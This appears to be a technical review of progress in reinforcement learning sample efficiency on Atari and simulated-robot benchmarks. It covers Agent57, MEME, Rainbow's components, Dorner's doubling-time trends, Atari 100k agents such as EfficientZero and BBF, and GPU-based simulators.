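All 32 policies share one pair of networks, one for the value of game rewards and the other for the value of novelty. Never Give Up had used a single network for both, which caused problems when the two rewards favored different behavior. Puigdomènech and colleagues demonstrated this in an empty room with one coin, where picking up the coin ends the episode. The best policy for game reward walks straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits every other square. As they increased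 the weight on novelty, the single network increasingly failed to learn the policy for game reward. Separate networks were much more robust. In the Atari game Surround, separating the networks raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

The last part is a controller that chooses among the 32 policies. Never Give Up gave them all equal playing time, so it wasted much of its experience on exploration in games it had already explored. In Agent57, each actor picks a policy at the start of an episode. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it favours policies that have recently scored well in the game, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on the most far-sighted policies. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to more far-sighted ones.

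In one of the paper's comparisons, R2D2 with a controller but no novelty reward beat the tester on 54 of the 57 games. It failed only on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, which are all hard to explore. The novelty reward was therefore essential for the 57-game milestone, but the version without it had a higher mean and median score than Agent57.

### The hardest games set the total

Agent57 outscored the human tester on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The other six games took longer, but only Skiing needed the full 78 billion. If the milestone had been human-level play on 51 games, it would have required about one-sixteenth as many frames. MuZero also outscored the tester on 51 games, but it scored at or near zero on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, and worse than random play on Skiing and Solaris.

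Skiing is difficult because the game gives its only reward at the end of the run. The player steers downhill through a series of gates, each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time, and the reward depends on that time. An agent that misses an early gate has to connect that mistake with a slightly worse result much later. With γ at 0.99, the final reward has almost no effect on the value of early moves, so the agent needs a discount factor closer to 1. But a value estimate that looks so far ahead is noisy, because it depends on everything that happens in between. Puigdomènech and colleagues attribute the many frames Skiing took to this noise.

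With its discount factor γ fixed at 0.9999, which gave distant rewards more weight, R2D2 reached 98% of the human tester's score on Skiing without the rest of Agent57. The same setting made R2D2 unstable across the full set of games. Agent57's controller let it use the high value in Skiing and lower ones elsewhere.

The human baseline also made Skiing unusually demanding. Random play scores −17,098 and the human tester scored −4,337. The best possible score is −3,272, which is only 108% on the human-normalized scale. An agent therefore has to play Skiing almost optimally to pass 100%, while in most games it can do so with far from perfect play.

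Agent57 narrowly beat the human tester on Skiing. Its final average was −4,203, a human-normalized score of 101%, and the standard deviation across its six runs was 608 points, more than four times its lead over the tester. With slightly different luck, it could have passed the tester billions of frames earlier or later, so the 78 billion figure is rough and a poor guide to how much experience the game requires. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, beat the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, and its largest saving over Agent57, a factor of 721, was on Skiing.

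### How much of the progress came from more frames?

Dorner found that the record median score doubled about every 12 months when frames were unlimited, but about every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames per game. Dorner interprets this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per sample.

The estimate rests on few data points, as Dorner acknowledges, and it is sensitive to which agents are included. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero for small amounts of data. It repeats the search on old experience with the latest network, which produces better training targets without new play. With 200 million frames it reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier agent under that limit. The median therefore rose from DQN's 79% to 731% in 57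 months, doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, additional frames would account for about a third of the progress rather than half.

The two versions of MuZero show how quickly the returns from additional frames diminish. The standard version used 100 times as many frames as MuZero Reanalyze, but its median score was only 2.8 times as high. The two versions also differ in other settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frames.

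The split also applies only to the median. Agent57 used at least twice as many frames as R2D2 and had nearly the same median score. Its extra experience went toward improving the worst games, which doesn't change the median.

### Desktop training and faster simulators

Since 2020, faster hardware has let people without a data centre do long runs. Clark and colleagues report that the agent in *Beyond The Rainbow* trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. That is at least 4,600 frames a second, about 19 times DQN's speed. The agent reaches an IQM of 740%, compared with 190% for Rainbow, and matches or beats the human score on 52 of 60 games.

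In 2018, Horgan and colleagues listed Rainbow's training time as ten days on one GPU, whereas Clark and colleagues put it at 35 hours. The algorithm is the same, so faster hardware and software presumably account for most of this sevenfold speed-up. The new agent's design accounts for the remaining factor of three, from 35 hours to under 12.

The program saves time mainly by playing 64 copies of the game in step and then making one large update. Over 200 million frames it makes about 780,000 updates, whereas Rainbow makes 12.5 million small ones. Large batches make better use of the GPU. Clark and colleagues used some of the time saved to train a bigger network, which contributed more to the score than any other change they tested. They wanted to make this kind of research affordable again, and cite an estimate of 34,200 GPU-hours for the original Rainbow study.

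The emulator can become the bottleneck in setups like this. It normally runs on the CPU while the network runs on the GPU, so the program has to keep moving data between them. *Octax* (2025), which presents arcade games that run on the GPU, reviews earlier attempts to speed up this process. CuLE, a 2020 version of the Atari environment for Nvidia GPUs, produced 40 to 190 million frames an hour on one chip, or 11,000 to 53,000 a second. EnvPool, which stays on the CPU, reached up to a million frames a second on high-end machines.

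Newer simulators are faster still. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games in JAX, a programming library that compiles code for GPUs and similar chips. On 15 test games, their versions ran at a million steps a second or more on one Nvidia A100. The two best CPU-based alternatives reached 360,000 and 280,000 steps a second on a 128-core machine. At a million steps a second, JAXtari could generate Agent57's 78 billion frames in about five and a half hours if each step covers four frames, or about 22 hours if each covers one.

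Older and cheaper chips can also reach such speeds. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes a separate project, also named Jaxtari, that reproduces the console itself in JAX. It ran Pong at about 3 million steps a second on a GTX 1080 Ti, an old gaming card, by simulating about 4,000 copies at once. A single copy ran at only about 2,500 steps a second on the same card, less than a tenth of its speed on a laptop processor. The GPU is only faster if the learning algorithm can use thousands of games in parallel. This favours methods that collect a lot of experience between updates over methods that learn as much as possible from each sample.

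Simulation is no longer the slow part of training. Delfosse and colleagues trained a PPO agent from screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour on one A100. At a million steps a second, running the games would take less than two minutes of that. When the agent received object positions instead of images, training took under 17 minutes, partly because the program no longer had to draw the screen.

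These results are not directly comparable with the older records because the games are hand-written imitations. PPO's learning curves look similar on the original and rewritten versions, but an agent trained on one cannot be expected to play the other without further training. Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing are as difficult for standard algorithms in JAXtari as in the original emulator, even though experience now takes far less compute to generate.

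## How fast did the samples needed for a fixed score fall?

The experience needed to match an old record shrank, even as record-setting agents used more and more. A fit to 13 algorithms found that the number of frames needed to reach DQN's median Atari score halved about every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. Beating the human tester on all 57 games took 78 billion frames in 2020 and 390 million in 2022, a 200-fold reduction, but that comparison involves only two agents, so it is much weaker evidence of a trend.

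### Building a trend from published curves

Dorner defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. An agent that needs half as many samples is twice as efficient, so the doubling time of sample efficiency is also the halving time of the samples needed.

Dorner built the Atari trend from published training curves, without rerunning any algorithms:

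1. Pick a target score, such as the median that DQN reached over the 57 games.
2. For each algorithm, read off the number of frames at which its curve first reaches the target.
3. At each publication date, note the record, meaning the fewest frames that any algorithm published so far had needed.
4. Fit an exponential to these records, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

A paper that fails to beat the record still adds a point in step 3. Suppose the record falls from 100 million frames to 50 million in one year, and several papers over the next two years fail to improve on it. A fit to the record-breaking results alone would give a doubling time of one year. Including the later papers makes the doubling time longer, because they show that progress had stopped.

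With DQN's score as the target, this method gives a doubling time of 11 months. Dorner repeated it with the scores of three DQN successors and got 10 months for Double DQN, 15 for Dueling DQN and 18 for C51.

### A doubling time from two points

Two results are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

doubling time = months between the results ÷ log₂(old samples / new samples)

DQN appeared in February 2015 and trained for 200 million frames. In October 2017, *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues) reported an agent that matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames. The number of frames needed therefore fell by a factor of about 28.6, or 4.84 halvings, in 32 months, which is one halving every 6.6 months.

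That doubling time is much shorter than 11 months, mainly because the calculation stops just after a large improvement. If the record had stayed at 7 million frames until November 2019, the last date in Dorner's Atari data, the same 4.84 doublings would have taken 57 months, or 11.8 months each. The record improved once more, in 2018, and then stalled.

The starting point is also uncertain, because DQN may have come close to its final score well before 200 million frames. If it did so at 100 million, the two-point doubling time rises from 6.6 to 8.3 months.

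### The parts of Rainbow

Rainbow combines six changes to DQN that other researchers had developed separately. Four of them affect what the network learns from each sample or which samples it trains on.

Double Q-learning corrects a bias in DQN's targets. Suppose three actions are all really worth 1, but the network estimates them at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. DQN takes the maximum, 1.3, so it systematically picks out estimates that are too high. Double Q-learning lets the main network choose the action and the target network score it:

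y = r + γ · Q̂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′)

The two networks make somewhat different errors. The target network might put the third action at 0.9, and the overestimate disappears.

Prioritized replay, which Ape-X later used too, draws surprising samples more often. The chance of drawing a sample is proportional to its last error raised to a power ω. Rainbow sets ω to 0.5, so a sample with four times the error is drawn twice as often. One drawback is that random events in a game keep producing large errors, so samples of them are drawn often even when there is nothing left to learn from them.

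Multi-step targets carry news of a reward back faster. DQN's target contains one real reward and then relies on an estimate. Rainbow uses three real rewards first:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ · (estimated value three steps later)

If a paddle movement in Pong wins a point 30 steps later, one-step targets need at least 30 successive updates to carry the reward back to that movement, while three-step targets need at least ten. Three-step targets are noisier, because more of each target depends on what happened in one game. Hessel and colleagues tried one, three and five steps, and three worked best by the end of training.

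Distributional learning estimates how likely each of an action's possible returns is, instead of estimating only their average. For example, an action that is equally likely to win or lose a point has the same average return as one that does nothing, but a different distribution. In C51, the 2017 agent that introduced this method, the network assigns a probability to each of 51 returns, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. To form a training target, the program takes the distribution for the next situation, multiplies its returns by the discount factor γ and adds the reward.

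The remaining two parts are a dueling network and noisy layers. A dueling network separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better each action is than average. Noisy layers add random noise to the network's weights, and training adjusts the size of that noise. Noisy layers replace DQN's fixed rate of random actions, so the agent can explore more in some situations than in others.

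Rainbow's median over the 57 games was 223%, against 79% for DQN and between 117% and 164% for agents with one or two of these parts. When Hessel and colleagues removed one part at a time, prioritized replay and multi-step targets mattered most. The full agent beat each of the two versions missing one of these parts on 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning or the dueling network made little difference to the median. The researchers suspect that limiting returns to between −10 and 10 already counteracts overestimation, which would leave less overestimation for double Q-learning to correct.

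Removing distributional learning from Rainbow made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, after which the reduced agent fell behind. Rainbow had already matched DQN's score after 7 million frames, so distributional learning seems to have contributed little to the 28.6-fold saving, although it matters for higher target scores.

Rainbow did not use much more computation per frame than DQN, so compute fell nearly as much as samples did. The running times of all the variants differed by less than 20%, and Rainbow matched DQN after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours.

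### The stagnation of 2016

Progress on Atari came in bursts, with little improvement in between. Double Q-learning, prioritized replay and dueling networks all appeared in 2015, and distributional learning and noisy layers followed in 2017. Dorner found only marginal improvement from the dueling version of Double DQN to C51, which appeared more than a year and a half later. Their final medians were also close, at 151% and 164% respectively.

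Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy gains by the end of 2015 and needed a new idea to make more progress. The distributional approach provided one in 2017, and within months others refined it and combined it with older methods. A smooth exponential hides this pattern, and someone who fitted a trend in late 2015 or late 2016 would have got very different forecasts.

Progress stalled for a second time after 2018. Dorner found that the number of frames needed to reach these targets on the full set of 57 games did not fall any further up to August 2020. By then, much of the field had turned to other goals, such as learning within very small training budgets or reaching human-level scores on the hardest games.

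### Faster progress on simulated robots

Dorner also studied continuous control, in which an agent sets the forces on the joints of a simulated body instead of pressing buttons. The tasks run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Most require moving forward with a body such as a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah" or a humanoid.

In one group of tasks, the agent receives the simulator's own state, such as joint angles and speeds. Doubling times for these tasks ranged from about 5 to 24 months and averaged 11.

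| Task | Lower target score | Doubling time (months) | Higher target score | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 24.0 | 3,000 | 8.0 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 16.4 | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,000 | 14.6 | 3,000 | 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 | 8.8 | 6,000 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | 2,000 | 6.5 | 6,000 | 4.8 |

On all five tasks, sample efficiency grew faster for the higher score. On Atari the pattern was roughly the reverse, and efficiency took longest to double for the two highest targets. Efficiency therefore does not consistently grow faster or slower for harder targets.

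In the other group of tasks, the agent receives only images. Doubling times ranged from about 4 to 9 months and averaged 5, but these tasks only became a standard benchmark in 2018, so the trend covers little more than two years. There was also an obvious gap to close between these agents and those with access to the simulator's state, which need far fewer samples because they don't have to infer the body's position and motion from images.

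World models, learned models of the environment like MuZero's, helped close the gap. The agent compresses each image into a short list of numbers, learns to predict the next list and the reward, and plans or practises on predicted experience instead of collecting more real experience. Small errors add up when the model predicts many steps ahead. Researchers limited these errors by starting short predictions from real stored situations, penalizing plans that stray far from the training data, or training the model to stay accurate over several steps.

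Other agents used prediction as a training task but did not plan or practise inside a world model. Their networks were trained to reconstruct images, or to produce similar outputs for slightly altered versions of the same image, so that they learned useful features before receiving much reward. Almost all the agents that improved the records, with or without a world model, learned off-policy, so they could reuse old samples.

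In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a few readings with large numerical ranges dominated the training of an agent that predicts its next set of joint readings. Its prediction error was hundreds of times larger on two hard tasks, Humanoid and Dog Run, than on the easier ones. Their own agent, which rescales the readings first, matches or beats leading agents with world models across 87 environments and takes much less time to train. The paper compares scores after fixed amounts of training, so it does not extend Dorner's series.

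### How much the fit can be trusted

Besides using the main method, Dorner fitted the Atari data using only record-breaking results. Another fit treated the record as a continuous line that stays flat until someone beats it. That fit requires choosing an end date.

| Score to match | All publications | Record-breaking results only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
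| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

*Doubling times in months.*

The choice of fit matters fairly little for DQN's score, where all four fits give between 8 and 12 months. For C51's score, the estimates range from 1.2 to 42.6 months. The record for that score changed only once in three years, soon after the series began, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the fit treats the flat period that followed. The upper end of the often-quoted range of 10 to 18 months is an estimate for C51's score, which the data barely constrain.

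The training curves also introduce error, because a single lucky crossing of the target can set a record that stands for years. The curves rarely reached the final scores reported in the same papers. DQN had the second-largest shortfall, which may make the first point in the series look too inefficient and exaggerate the trend. However, the curves for seven of the 13 algorithms come from a single team's comparison in the *Rainbow* paper.

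Dorner could not retune the older algorithms. Their developers mostly wanted high final scores and had little reason to save samples, since Atari frames take little compute to generate. If DQN could have reached its score in far fewer frames with different settings, some of the measured progress reflects only a change in researchers' goals. Later work with very small sample budgets showed that retuning alone can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

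Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the ranking of algorithms at 200 million frames does not hold at 100,000 agent steps. At 100,000 steps, the dueling network from 2016 outscores C51 and two later distributional agents, all of which outscore it after long training. Korkmaz argues that a richer model of value needs more data before it helps. Many papers on training with little data had compared their agents with distributional ones but not with the dueling network, which made their improvements look larger than they were.

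The choice of tasks probably also biases the result. Dorner picked popular benchmarks because they have enough published results to fit a curve, but researchers tend to keep working on tasks where they are making progress. There was almost no comparable data for physical robots, where samples are most expensive. One set of real-robot benchmarks from 2018 had been cited 31 times by 2020, but only one of the citing papers reported a result on it.

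Even an exponential trend that fit the data perfectly could not continue for long. On Walker Walk, a control task in which the agent sees images, the samples needed for a score of 400 halved every 4.5 months. Dorner calculated that at this rate the task would need just one sample within six and a half years, which is about 17 halvings, enough to reduce 165,000 samples to one. That would be early 2027, since the data end in August 2020. An agent cannot learn to walk from a single step of experience, so the trend has to slow well before then. An exponential could hold for longer on tasks that still need millions of samples, because they are further from this limit.

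### Beating the tester on all 57 games

Beating the human tester on every game is a harder target than DQN's median. Puigdomènech and colleagues first did it in March 2020 with Agent57, using 78 billion frames. In September 2022, Kapturowski and colleagues did it in 390 million frames with MEME, an agent built on Agent57.

MEME's designers wanted signals about rare rewards to spread through the network faster. The obvious ways to do this made training unstable, so most of their work went into removing the instability. They describe four main changes.

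DQN and Agent57 compute targets with an older copy of the network, so what the network learns affects the targets only when that copy is refreshed. MEME computes targets with the current network. To keep its estimates from diverging, it skips a sample if the current estimate is more than a set distance from the older copy's estimate and the update would push it further away. Suppose the older copy values an action at 5, the allowed distance is 1 and the current estimate is 6.5. MEME would skip a sample with a target of 8, which would push the estimate further from 5, but would learn from one with a target of 4, which would bring it back.

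MEME learns 16 policies at once. The policies weigh novelty and distant rewards differently, so their values can differ greatly in size, and those with large values would otherwise dominate training. To prevent this, MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size. It also trains every policy on all the experience, whereas Agent57 trained each policy only on the experience that policy had collected.

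MEME uses a deeper network based on NFNet, an image-recognition design without normalization layers. These layers usually make deep networks easier to train, but several common types made the agent worse in early tests. Agent57 needed separate networks for game rewards and novelty. MEME is stable enough to share most of one network between them, which saves computation and lets both learn from the same visual features.

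An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can switch actions after a tiny update, for example when two actions are valued at 0.70 and 0.71. These switches make the training targets noisy. MEME trains an extra output to imitate the network's choices, which averages them over many updates. It uses this steadier policy both to act and to compute targets.

Kapturowski and colleagues tested the changes on eight games by removing them one at a time. Going back to targets from the older copy hurt performance the most. MEME also replays each stored sequence six times on average. Raising this number from three to six clearly helped, but raising it to ten brought only moderate gains on some games.

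The actors produced about 13,000 frames a second, so 390 million frames take a little over eight hours. MEME reaches the human level in every game with far fewer frames than Agent57, but it may not reach Agent57's highest scores more efficiently. Its median score after a billion frames was 1,185%, below Agent57's 1,933% after 90 billion.

### Why four months is not a trend

In the 30 months between the two papers, the number of frames needed fell from 78 billion to 390 million, a factor of 200, or 7.6 halvings. This implies that the number halved about every 3.9 months (30 / 7.6), nearly three times as fast as the trend for DQN's score.

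An exponential fits any two points perfectly, so the data cannot show whether it is the right curve. The result also varies greatly from game to game.

| Comparison of Agent57 and MEME | Reduction in frames | Implied halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 games | 200-fold | 3.9 |
| Mean reduction per game | 63-fold | 5.0 |
| Median reduction per game | 35-fold | 5.8 |
| Skiing (largest reduction) | 721-fold | 3.2 |
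| Road Runner (smallest reduction) | 9-fold | 9.5 |

The headline factor of 200 compares totals set by different games. Skiing set Agent57's total, but MEME passed the tester on Skiing after about 108 million frames, a 721-fold reduction, so another game must have set MEME's total of 390 million. The median reduction is a better guide to how much more efficient MEME is on a typical game.

The two agents also had different goals. Agent57 was meant to reach the human level on every game, with little regard for how much experience that took, and MEME was meant to do the same with less experience. The first attempt to reduce a requirement usually reduces it a lot and leaves less room for the next attempt. MEME's designers tuned its settings on eight games that included Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, all among the hardest in the set. That is reasonable if the goal is to beat all 57,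 but it directs effort at the games that determine the total experience needed.

Both agents come from DeepMind, and the teams overlapped. An independent laboratory starting from another method might have needed a very different number of samples. Go-Explore, from another group, also reached human level across the games, but it relied on a simplified view of the screen designed specifically for Atari, so it is not a comparable third data point.

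The 200-fold reduction itself is well supported. Kapturowski and colleagues trained six runs per game and saw little variation between them. With sticky actions, which prevent an agent from memorising button presses, MEME needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million. Using that figure would lengthen the halving time only from 3.9 to 4.1 months.

### Results since 2020

One later result extends the fixed-score series to a higher target. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports that a modified Rainbow reached a median of 206% on 53 games after 10 million frames. The original Rainbow had reached 223% on 57 games after 200 million. If the two scores are treated as equal, the frames needed fell 20-fold in 49 months, or halved every 11 months, which agrees well with Dorner's estimates. The scores are only roughly comparable, though, because the later one is slightly lower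 and omits four games. The paper also gives the 10 million figure in both "frames" and "transitions". If it meant 10 million agent steps, the reduction would be only fivefold and the halving time 21 months.

Most work since then has fixed the budget and tried to raise the score or shorten the training time. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) added memory to the desktop agent from *Beyond The Rainbow* and raised its interquartile mean by 35.6% at 200 million frames. Memory normally takes a lot of computation because the program has to reprocess a long series of images for every update. This version runs each image once through a fixed, pretrained network and stores the result. The score gain alone doesn't show how many frames were saved, because that depends on how quickly the older agent's score was still rising.

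No later agent appears to have beaten MEME's 390 million frames on all 57 games. If the four-month trend had continued, the requirement would have fallen to about 68,000 frames, or 19 minutes of play per game, by October 2026. That month, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested four agents on ten especially difficult games with a budget of 200 million frames, or 38 days of play. None beat the human reference on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Solaris, Skiing or Pitfall, and none scored above zero on Pitfall.

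Their own agent, Wayfarer, learns "options", which are skills that last many steps but that the agent can choose with a single decision. In Private Eye, reaching an important item takes about 600 correct decisions in a row, and after 6% of training, one learned option could reach it. After 100 million frames, the median score on the ten games was 2.5 times as high with options as without them. Even so, Wayfarer's interquartile mean at 200 million frames was only 65% of the human level.

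MEME had done better with the same number of frames four years earlier. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, it outscored the tester on 54 of the 57 games, so it must have beaten the tester on at least two of the five games where all four newer agents fell short. The comparison is inexact because Wayfarer learns from a single copy of the game, while MEME gathers experience from over a hundred at once, and the two papers score their agents differently. But it gives no sign that the rapid fall in samples needed between 2020 and 2022 continued.

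## How did agents learn Atari games from two hours of play?

The Atari 100k test limits an agent to 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or one hour and 51 minutes of play per game. SimPLe, the agent that introduced the test in 2019, reached a median human-normalized score of 14%. Two years later, EfficientZero passed 100%. Some agents got more from the limited experience by training on each sample hundreds of times. Others learned a world model of the game and either planned ahead in it before each move or practised inside it. All of them trained a separate network for each game.

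### How much came from retuning?

SimPLe learns to predict a game's next frames from the player's actions, then trains its policy inside the predicted game. Its results suggested that a world model was the key to learning from little data. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) and Kielak (2020) disagreed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their argument that Rainbow, which has no world model, does about as well as SimPLe when tuned for short training.

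One change was to update the agent more often. Rainbow normally makes one update every four agent steps, which is enough when it has 50 million steps of experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version, DER, makes one update at every step. It reached a median of 19%, and Kielak's version reached 20%, both above SimPLe's 14%. SimPLe had the higher mean, at 44% against 35% for DER and 26% for Kielak's version. The retuned agents therefore performed roughly as well as SimPLe, without the computation a world model requires.

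Retuning explains much of the progress up to 2021. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that retuning alone brought another agent, DrQ, to an interquartile mean of 28%. SPR, the best agent before EfficientZero, added a new training task and reached 34%.

EfficientZero's interquartile mean is 102%, three times SPR's. Ye and colleagues also trained MuZero, which EfficientZero is based on, with the same settings. MuZero's median was 23% and EfficientZero's was 109%, so the difference must come from the changes to the method.

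The case is less clear for BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, because several of its improvements are new settings, which its designers might have fitted to the 26 games. To check, they removed BBF's components one at a time on 29 other Atari games, and most of the components helped even more there.

### Reusing samples without overfitting

Rainbow's standard training uses each sample about eight times on average. An agent with only 100,000 samples can use each one much more often, but the network then tends to overfit to its early experience and learns less from later experience.

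SPR, which BBF builds on, gives the network more to learn from each sample. Besides estimating values, the network predicts its own internal description of upcoming screens. This provides a training signal at every step, even when the agent scores no points. SPR makes two updates per agent step.

To reduce overfitting, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) proposed periodically resetting the last layers of the network to random weights. D'Oro and colleagues (2023) extended resets to the earlier layers in their agent, SR-SPR, which could then make 16 updates per step without getting worse. A reset erases most of what the network has learned but leaves the replay buffer intact, so the network can quickly relearn from all the agent's past experience.

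BBF combines resets with a much larger network, and works as follows.

1. After each agent step, the program makes eight updates, each on 32 stored samples.
2. Every 40,000 updates, or about five and a half minutes of play, it resets the final layers completely. It moves the weights of the earlier, image-processing layers halfway towards random values. SR-SPR had moved them only 20% of the way.
3. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces the number of real rewards in each training target from ten to three, which trades speed for accuracy.
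4. Over the same period, it raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at the start and 74% at the end.
5. Throughout, it shrinks the weights slightly at each update, a standard precaution against overfitting called weight decay.

In total BBF makes 800,000 updates, so it uses the average sample about 250 times.

BBF's network has 15 layers instead of DQN's three convolutional ones, and each layer is four times its usual width. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's original network without BBF's other changes, its performance collapsed. With those changes, scores kept rising up to four times the usual width and then levelled off. At every replay ratio they tested, BBF's interquartile mean was about 45 percentage points above SR-SPR's.

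### Planning in a learned model

EfficientZero is a version of MuZero, which searches through possible future moves before it acts. MuZero had set records with 20 billion frames but did poorly with 400,000. Ye and colleagues identified and fixed three weaknesses in MuZero.

MuZero learns its model of the game only from rewards, values and the results of its own searches. These are a few numbers per step, and many of the rewards are zero. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict the hidden state, the network's internal description of the game, that will follow an action. When the next screen arrives, the network computes the hidden state from it, and training moves the prediction closer to that state. Each comparison covers hundreds of numbers.

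Exact timing is also hard to predict. In Pong, a player can see that a misplaced paddle will miss the ball, but not on which frame the point will be lost. MuZero has to predict the reward at each future step, and its errors add up as it looks further ahead. EfficientZero instead predicts the total reward over the next several steps.

The last weakness is in MuZero's training targets, which add five real rewards from a stored game to an estimate of what follows. Those rewards came from an older policy's actions, and the current policy might do better. EfficientZero uses one fewer real reward for every 30,000 training steps since it collected the sample, down to a minimum of one, so a sample 60,000 steps old contributes three. It then estimates the rest by running a new search from the point where the real rewards end.

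Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time:

| Version | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194.3 | 109.0 |
| Without comparing hidden states | 88.1 | 34.0 |
| Without predicting total rewards | 148.2 | 55.2 |
| Without the correction for old samples | 147.5 | 83.6 |
| MuZero with the same settings | 56.2 | 22.7 |

Comparing hidden states mattered most. SPR uses a very similar training task, and BBF also did substantially worse without that task. The same idea therefore helped agents both with and without planning.

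EfficientZero's median also appears as 116% or 112%. The 116% comes from one sentence in the paper that conflicts with its abstract and results table. Schwarzer and colleagues calculated 112%, which differs from 109% because of a single game, Q\*bert. Ye and colleagues list two scores for it, 13,782 and 14,449, and it is one of the two middle-ranked games that determine the median.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changed how the agent searches and how it learns from old samples. The new search examines 16 simulated steps per move instead of 50. For older samples, the training target is the average of all the value estimates made during a fresh search, with no rewards from the old policy. In Asterix, the agent scored 61,810 with this target and 26,023 with the ordinary one.

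Wang and colleagues report a mean of 243% and a median of 129%. Their scores for the individual games give 268% and 123%, but both pairs are higher than EfficientZero's. They do not report an interquartile mean, but it can be estimated at about 130% by dropping the six best and six worst games and averaging the rest. The same method gives 105% for EfficientZero, close to its published 102%. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still listed EfficientZero V2 as the record holder.

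### Practising inside a world model

An agent can also use its world model only for training. It then picks each real move with a single pass through its network, without a search. SimPLe worked this way, and most later versions follow the same cycle:

1. The agent plays the real game for a short time and stores the experience.
2. The world model trains on the stored experience. It compresses each screen into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will end.
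3. The agent practises inside the model. It chooses actions, receives predicted results and improves its policy by trial and error.
4. The improved agent returns to the real game, where it may reach situations that the model has not yet seen.

These agents differ mainly in how their models make predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Plus Transformers Equals Efficiency* describes how IRIS (2023) turns each frame into a series of tokens and uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the tokens of the next frame. STORM (2023) also uses a transformer. DreamerV3 predicts a probability distribution over compressed codes, so it can represent several possible outcomes. It practises on imagined sequences of 15 steps, about one second of play. DIAMOND (2024) predicts whole images with diffusion, an image-generation technique that starts with random noise and gradually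 removes it.

IRIS had a mean of 105%, but its median was 29% and it beat the human tester in only nine games.

*Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reported the first human-level median for an agent that does not plan. Later versions of that agent are called Simulus. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the agent with the recommended settings and got a median of 74%.

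Peng and colleagues then improved Simulus by having its world model predict "events" as well as images. An event is a sudden change at a point on the screen, such as a ball arriving or a brick disappearing. Predicting events focuses the model on moving objects, which often matter more than the background. The program turns off this part of the training when too much of the screen changes at once, because that usually means a new scene. The new agent, EASimulus, raised the mean from 161% to 182% and the interquartile mean from 91% to 100.4%.

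Peng and colleagues call this the first superhuman interquartile mean for a method with a world model, but they excluded agents that plan, including EfficientZero, from the comparison. Five runs per game are also too few to reliably distinguish a score of 100.4% from one slightly below 100%.

### Scores and training time

The table gives human-normalized scores in percent and the training time for one run on one game. The scores for DreamerV3 and Simulus come from Peng and colleagues' reruns. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

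| Agent | Year | Approach | Mean | Median | IQM | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Practice in a world model | 44.3 | 14.4 | – | – |
| DER | 2019 | Retuned Rainbow | 35.0 | 18.9 | 18.3 | – |
| SPR | 2021 | Sample reuse | 61.6 | 39.6 | 33.7 | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Planning | 194.5 | 111.6 | 102.0 | 28–34 |
| IRIS | 2023 | Practice in a world model | 104.6 | 28.9 | 50.1 | 84 (A100) |
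| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Practice in a world model | 115.0 | 57.5 | 52.1 | 12 (V100) |
| SR-SPR | 2023 | Sample reuse | 127.2 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 6 (A100) |
| BBF | 2023 | Sample reuse | 224.7 | 91.7 | 104.5 | 5–6 (A100) |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Practice in a world model | 145.9 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 98 (A100) |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Planning | 242.8 | 128.6 | about 130 | – |
| Simulus | 2025 | Practice in a world model | 160.9 | 73.7 | 91.3 | – |
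| EASimulus | 2026 | Practice in a world model | 181.8 | 77.3 | 100.4 | – |

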